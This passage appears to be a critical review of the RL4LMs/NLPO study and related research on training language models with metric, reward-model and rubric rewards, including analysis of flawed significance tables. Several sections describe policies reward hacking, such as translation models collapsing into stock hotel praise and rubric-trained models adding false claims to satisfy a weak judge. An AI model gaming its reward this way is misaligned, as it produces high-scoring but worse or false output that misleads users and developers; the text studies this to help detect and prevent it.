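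When neither method has a warm start, the human ratings reported by Ramamurthy and colleagues show NLPO significantly worse than PPO on two tasks and indistinguishable from it on the other three. Averaged over the five tasks, coherence is 3.43 for PPO and 3.19 for NLPO. These results do not support the paper's summary of the ratings, which ranks NLPO as equal to or better than PPO in this setting.

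### After a warm start

Most of the difference between PPO and NLPO disappears when both start from a supervised model, and raters saw little benefit from adding either one. On CommonGen, they scored the supervised model alone higher than the versions further trained with PPO or NLPO. Its lead over the PPO version is borderline significant (p = 0.050 for coherence and 0.045 for common sense), and its lead over the NLPO version is not significant. On ToTTo, the three models scored within 0.1 of each other on both scales.

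The researchers had expected supervised training followed by PPO to beat supervised training alone, because it scored higher on the automatic metrics. They report that human raters favored supervised training alone on two of the five tasks. They conclude that metrics usually match human ratings once the text is natural enough, and that where the two differ, the policy may be hacking the reward in ways that people notice but the metrics don't detect.

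The first conclusion fits film reviews and the large gap between models with and without supervised training. The second is plausible, but CommonGen is a poor test of it because the raters did not see the list of required words. In the sausage example, the supervised model left out the hat, writing "A man is cutting sausage on an apron in a kitchen". The warm-started NLPO model included it, writing "A man cuts sausage in a hat on an apron in the kitchen." The second sentence meets more of the task's requirements but sounds odder, and a rater who did not know that "hat" was required would reasonably prefer the first. Reinforcement learning had raised the share of concepts used, so some of its lower ratings may result from following the instructions. The decline was also partly visible in the metrics, since SPICE fell below the supervised model's score.

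### The significance tables

The summary table lists warm-started NLPO as better than warm-started PPO in human judgment on all five tasks. Most of the p-values for this comparison are very low, and several cannot be right as printed.

The researchers used Tukey's test, which compares every pair of models while allowing for the number of comparisons. Its statistic is

q = |difference between the two averages| / √(V / n)

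where V is the variance of the ratings within models, pooled over all of them, and n is the number of ratings per model. When n is equal, the denominator is the same for every pair, so a larger difference must have an equal or smaller p-value. The published tables break this rule repeatedly.

| Task and scale | Lead of warm-started NLPO over warm-started PPO | A larger gap in the same table |
|---|---|---|
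| Film reviews, sentiment | 0.090 (p = 0.035) | 0.177, NLPO and supervised (p = 0.404) |
| CommonGen, coherence | 0.113 (p = 0.008) | 0.140, supervised and warm-started NLPO (p = 0.601) |
| Summaries, coherence | 0.087 (p = 0.009) | 0.093, NLPO and PPO (p = 0.900) |
| Summaries, quality | 0.013 (p = 0.009) | 0.227, supervised and PPO (p = 0.394) |
| Dialogue, quality | 0.107 (p = 0.009) | 0.110, supervised and warm-started PPO (p = 0.896) |

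The rows may come from separate tests. In the film-review table, for example, all the rows for warm-started models are grouped at the end, which may mean the researchers added them later. A separate test could have a different denominator, and a test of only two models would need no correction for multiple comparisons.

But that cannot explain the summary-quality row, where a gap of 0.013 over 150 ratings is a total of two points. The p-value would be lowest in a paired test where two ratings differed by one point and the other 148 were identical, and even then it would be about 0.16, not 0.009. So at least some of these entries are probably mistakes.

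Without those p-values, the claim that the mask helps after a warm start rests on small differences in average ratings. Warm-started NLPO is ahead of warm-started PPO on both scales in all five tasks, by 0.01 to 0.14 points. If the algorithms were equally good and the tasks independent, NLPO would lead on coherence in all five about once in 32 tries. NLPO may have a slight advantage, but the ratings do not establish one on any single task.

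### Summaries and dialogue

The summary ratings are weak evidence of accuracy because workers did not have to read the whole article, though the rating page hid the controls for 15 seconds to encourage them to read some of it. Workers gave the human-written summaries 3.89 for coherence, below every model except the untrained one. Warm-started NLPO scored highest for coherence at 4.30, followed by supervised training at 4.25 and warm-started PPO at 4.21. For quality, those three scored between 3.97 and 3.99, and the human-written summaries scored 3.77.

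The ratings don't show that the models summarized better than journalists. One sample article reports that Inverness beat Celtic 3–2 at football. Four of the six models gave a wrong score in their summaries, including the supervised model (2–0) and warm-started PPO (1–0). A reader who had only skimmed the article could easily miss this. The ratings therefore also don't show whether the drop in automatic factual-consistency scores under reinforcement learning alone mattered to the reader.

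In dialogue, the two scales point in opposite directions.

| Training | Coherence | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.84 | 3.20 |
| PPO | 4.18 | 3.32 |
| NLPO | 4.18 | 3.35 |
| Supervised | 3.96 | 3.59 |
| Supervised + PPO | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| Supervised + NLPO | 4.13 | 3.58 |

Human readers rated replies from reinforcement learning alone as more coherent than those from supervised training but lower in quality, and the tables mark both differences as significant. Ramamurthy and colleagues count the task as a win for reinforcement learning, but it won only on coherence. Reinforcement learning may have produced replies that fit the conversation but added little to it, though this is a guess from only three sample conversations. In one, NLPO answered an offer of lamb kebabs with "well I like that", while the supervised model's reply drifted to thirst and a bus and broke off mid-sentence.

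### A reward learned from people's choices

The researchers also tried putting human judgment into the reward. They took CommonGen prompts for which both the supervised model and the warm-started NLPO model had tried to use every concept, and showed workers one sentence from each. Three workers chose the better sentence in each of 417 pairs. Their agreement was again low (alpha 0.28).

The researchers trained a reward model, a network that predicts which sentence people will prefer, on these choices. It was a T5 with 11 billion parameters, 50 times the size of the policy. Its ROC AUC on held-out pairs was 69.5, meaning it would score a randomly chosen preferred sentence above a randomly chosen rejected one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The held-out fifth of the data contained only about 83 pairs, so the figure is rough.

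The new reward did not replace the automatic metric but added to it:

reward = METEOR + preference score / (1 + number of missing concepts)

Leaving out one concept halves the preference term. The researchers then trained a warm-started policy on this reward and compared it with one trained on METEOR alone. Workers preferred the new policy's sentence 682 times and the METEOR policy's 587 times (54% to 46%).

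The paper gives a p-value below 0.01 for this result, which is about right if all 1,269 choices are independent. But the researchers repeated the earlier procedure, in which three workers judge each pair. Their verdicts on the same pair are not independent, so the evidence is probably weaker. The new reward also differs from METEOR in two ways, the learned preference and the explicit penalty for missing concepts, and the comparison does not show how much each contributed. It does suggest that a few hundred human choices can improve on an overlap metric, though only slightly in this case.

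## What other studies found

Ramamurthy and colleagues tested metrics, a KL penalty and a mask together, on small models. Other researchers have studied these separately, using designs suited to different questions. Training on one metric and scoring with several others can reveal flaws in the training metric. Researchers can measure when further training starts to do harm by using a large reward model in place of human judgment. A mathematical proof can show that a KL penalty sometimes fails, but not how often. The mask has received the least attention, and most of the outside evidence about it concerns its rationale.

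### Early experiments with metrics as rewards

By 2016 researchers were using word-overlap scores as rewards. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces the practice through translation, image captioning and summarization. In supervised training a model predicts each word from the correct earlier words, but in use it has to continue from words it generated itself. Training on the metric removed that mismatch, but it also produced high-scoring text that read badly. Researchers responded by mixing the supervised objective back in or by writing extra reward functions by hand.

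Choshen, Abend and colleagues (2020), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, doubted that the reward was responsible for the gains. They proved that one of the most common methods does not maximize the expected reward, and showed that others take impractically long to converge. They concluded that reinforcement learning probably helps only where the model is already close to the right translation, and suggested that the gains might come from a change in the shape of the probability distribution. For example, if a model gives the right word a probability of 0.4 and the next most likely word 0.3, any training that concentrates probability on the most likely word will improve the translation, even if the reward carries no information.

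Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested these claims in a wider range of settings, including adapting a model to a new subject area, and reported evidence against them. They found that results depend on how much the model explores and how the rewards are scaled. A simple check for any particular experiment is to repeat the training with random rewards.

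### When a metric breaks under training

According to Gehrmann, metrics that compare meanings greatly reduced the reward hacking seen with word overlap. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) report less reassuring results in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. They trained translation models in the ordinary supervised way, then trained them further on one metric at a time, using six metrics and six language directions. Their method generates 12 candidate translations of each sentence, scores them and shifts probability towards the better ones, without a KL penalty. The table shows the English-to-German results, with each change measured from the supervised model. COMET is another learned metric, and a fall of more than 100% means its score dropped below zero.

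| Metric used for training | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −574% |

The model trained on BLEURT largely stopped translating. For more than a third of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced one of two almost identical German texts praising a hotel's location and staff. BLEURT scored this text 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." A German-to-English model trained on BARTScore repeated the word "Mallorca!" instead.

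The translation data contained many hotel reviews, so the model could easily produce similar sentences. BLEURT's training data came from the same corpora, which Yan and colleagues think made it score such sentences too highly. BARTScore gives higher scores to text that another language model would easily generate, such as simple repetition. The BLEURT flaw also depended on the target language. When the models translated into English, the other metrics stayed steady or improved.

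Adding the supervised objective to the BLEURT reward prevented the collapse, as did averaging BLEURT with BERTScore. With BLEURT alone, the outputs had only as much variety as about 96 equally common sentences, whereas nearly all 3,003 were different when BERTScore was added. This result supports scoring each task with several metrics, as GRUE does, but the study also put more than one metric in the reward. However, the method can only find flaws that the other metrics don't share, and no human readers rated the translations.

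### When BLEU works

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, used BLEU as the reward for following general instructions, a task where one would expect word overlap to do badly. Each prompt came with a reference answer. In the pool they drew on, people wrote about half of these answers and language models wrote the rest. From 50,000 prompts, they selected the 5,000 where the untrained model scored lowest. They trained on these with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, as judged by another language model.

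| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU came close to an 8-billion-parameter reward model on all three models, though supervised training did slightly better than both on Llama. Random rewards brought almost no gain on one Qwen model and harmed the other, which counters the objection that Choshen and colleagues raised, at least for those two models.

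The human evidence is more limited. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. One judged the BLEU model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. Those figures include ties, so the second reader preferred the reward model's answer outright in 47.5% of pairs. These results are compatible with rough equality or a modest disadvantage for the BLEU model.

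The contrast with Yan and colleagues is smaller than it first seems, because BLEU did not collapse in their experiments either. It failed to improve, probably because they had already selected the supervised model by its BLEU score. The contrast with CommonGen and ToTTo is more puzzling, and several differences could explain it.

The starting models were much stronger than T5-base. Qwen2.5-7B has about 32 times as many parameters and could already answer many instructions, so it produced some good answers for the reward to reinforce. Llama was weaker at this, and Chang and colleagues first gave it supervised training on the whole pool of 50,000 prompts, which was in effect a warm start.

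The metric and the references were also harder to game. BLEU combines matches of one, two, three and four consecutive words and penalizes short outputs, so the sausage word list that scored 0.4 on ROUGE-1 would score close to zero. A long reference answer also contains facts and formatting that a model is unlikely to match by accident. BLEU with five references matched the human preference on 74.2% of 889 prompts, compared with 76.7% for the 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. With a single reference from a very weak model, BLEU's agreement fell to 60.9%.

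Chang and colleagues also trained only briefly, making one pass through the data in about 1,250 batches. Yan and colleagues' English-to-German model took 5,750 steps to reach its highest BLEURT score, and other learned metrics improved along with BLEURT early in that run. Batches in one study are not equivalent to steps in the other, but a longer BLEU run might reveal a weakness, and Chang and colleagues say they did not fully explore training time. Nobody has varied these factors one by one, so their relative importance is unknown.

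### Does a KL penalty do more than stop training early?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), published the same month as the RL4LMs paper, describes an experiment in which the true goal was known. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the "gold" standard in place of people. The researchers used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then trained policies on a proxy and tracked the gold score.

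The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, a good fit was

R(d) = d · (α − β log d)

where R is the gain in gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). If α were 1 and β were 0.5, the gold score would peak at a divergence of about 7.4 and return to its starting value at about 55. A better proxy has a smaller β, which moves the peak further out. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. How the curve changes with the amount of preference data is less clear, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

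When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the policy got a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but its gold score was no higher. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, so its effect was like stopping the run early. Because it also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, they left it out of all their other experiments. They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

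This is consistent with the film-review results, where removing the penalty made the text less coherent. Those runs were the same length with and without the penalty, so the unpenalized policies ended much further from GPT-2. One could distinguish between the two explanations by stopping an unpenalized run at the divergence the penalized run reached and comparing the reviews. If Gao and colleagues are right, readers would find both sets of reviews about equally good. The penalty would still be useful in practice, because stopping at the right moment requires a measure of true quality, which people training on ROUGE usually lack.

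(The same experiments found that reward models learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. That makes the 417 pairs behind the CommonGen preference reward look few, although CommonGen is a much narrower task.)

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty can fail altogether. They wrote the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a text and X is the error in the reward. The error is "heavy-tailed" if, in texts from the starting model, the frequency of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential as their size grows. In that case, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model.

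For example, suppose the starting model writes a text whose error exceeds x with probability 1/x². A new policy raises that probability to 10/x and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by at least about 10, whatever x is. The KL divergence is about 0.08 for x = 1,000 and about 0.00015 for x = 1,000,000. As x grows, the policy produces these high-error texts less often, but each one earns a higher reward, and the KL penalty shrinks towards zero. Nearly all of the policy's texts are the same as before, so their true value has not improved.

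When the error is light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, texts with extreme error are too rare for this trick to work. If the error is also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty can raise true value without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and the researchers say real reward models seem to violate it.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched for texts that one of the models overrated. Using the best of these texts 1% of the time would have added 13.35 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02, too little to make the exploit worthwhile.

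ROUGE, METEOR and a classifier's probability all lie between 0 and 1, so no single text can earn an enormous reward, which rules out the catastrophic case. The stock praise in the film reviews was therefore a more ordinary kind of hacking. The policy earned a moderately higher reward on many texts, but it had to move far from GPT-2 to do so, and a KL penalty is well suited to limiting that movement.

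The RLHF Book notes that much recent training for reasoning leaves out the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. A likely reason is that a program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, so the reward contains less error and the penalty is less necessary. That reason does not apply to summaries or medical advice.

### Vocabulary size and the mask

NLPO's mask is based on the hypothesis that a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens makes training unstable. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Back to Basics*, at least for models that have already had supervised training, because these models put most of their probability on a few tokens at each step. In a Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the most probable token had about 60% of the probability at each step after the first, and the top 16 together had more than 90%.

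Ahmadian and colleagues compared PPO with REINFORCE, a much older and simpler algorithm that treats the whole answer as one action. They used models of about 7 billion parameters, a learned reward model and a KL penalty. PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of the training signal, and removing it did no harm. REINFORCE did better than PPO. With GPT-4 as judge, its summaries beat the reference summaries in 70.7% of comparisons, against 67.6% for PPO. On dialogue with Llama, the win rates were 55.3% for REINFORCE and 32.0% for PPO. Ramamurthy and colleagues had left REINFORCE out of the RL4LMs study because earlier work had found PPO strictly better.

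These results conflict with the film-review runs, where treating the continuation as a single action made training unstable. The starting model may explain the difference, since those runs began from a small GPT-2 without supervised training on the task. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute earlier reports of instability to weak starting models.

If *Back to Basics* is right, NLPO's mask has little to remove once a model has had a warm start, which fits the tiny differences between warm-started PPO and NLPO. But small probabilities add up over a text. If the mask excluded tokens with a combined probability of 5% at each step, about 91% of 48-token texts generated without it would contain at least one such token. Whether that matters depends on whether these tokens are mistakes or just less common words. *Back to Basics* does not settle this, because it did not test NLPO or rewards such as ROUGE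 and BLEU, and did not study reward hacking.

There is almost no direct outside evidence on NLPO. ICLR accepted the 2022 paper for an oral presentation and listed it among the top 25%, which shows that the conference valued the work as a whole. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024), on generating paraphrases that expose errors in classifiers, has an appendix titled as a comparison of NLPO with PPO, but it only repeats the argument about vocabulary size and gives no scores. No independent replication of NLPO's reported advantage over PPO has turned up.

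### Rewards for open-ended text today

Reward models and language-model judges have since taken over much of the role that ROUGE and METEOR played. Gehrmann argues that researchers who build them have neglected lessons from the older field of metrics, and offers two small tests. On difficult English-to-Chinese translations, a three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters picked the better version 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. On Chinese-to-English translations, the metric was right 59% of the time and GPT-4o 77%. The second test was judging whether an article supports a summary. A model trained specifically for this task had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, while general language models reached between 0.42 and 0.50. BLEURT also agreed well with people until a model trained on it. Because both of Gehrmann's tests use fixed texts, they provide little evidence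 about what happens when a policy trains against the scorer.

Many developers now use rubrics for open-ended answers. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria written for one prompt, and a language model judges which of them an answer meets:

reward = weight of the criteria met / total weight

Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for the dose and 2 for advice to see a doctor. An answer with only the drug and the advice gets 7 of the 10 points, a score of 0.7. A false statement elsewhere in the answer doesn't lower the score unless a criterion mentions it.

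Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B), and had three frontier models check the results. At regular intervals they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three checkers rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge about as much as the 7-billion-parameter one, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger and smaller policies overoptimize to a similar degree.

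On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. The researchers found a warning sign in the policy's probabilities that takes fewer resources to measure. They put the rubric in the prompt, had the policy write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. That gap stopped closing at about the time the checkers' scores peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

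Some problems remained even with a better judge. After medical training with the strong judge, the three checker models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they did not use the rubric. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

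The rubric design is a plausible cause, since about 90% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. Answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The CommonGen sentence about "sausage in a hat" was a small example of the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link to rubric design as a correlation, and they trained each configuration only once. They also used language models to judge overall quality, so those judgments are not equivalent to the human ratings in the 2022 study.

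Several groups are working on remedies. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to produce hacking reliably and identify when it begins. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at every training step, which makes it harder for a policy to specialize in particular criteria. To measure hacking, the paper compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from a different model family, but cautions that the stronger judge is not ground truth either.
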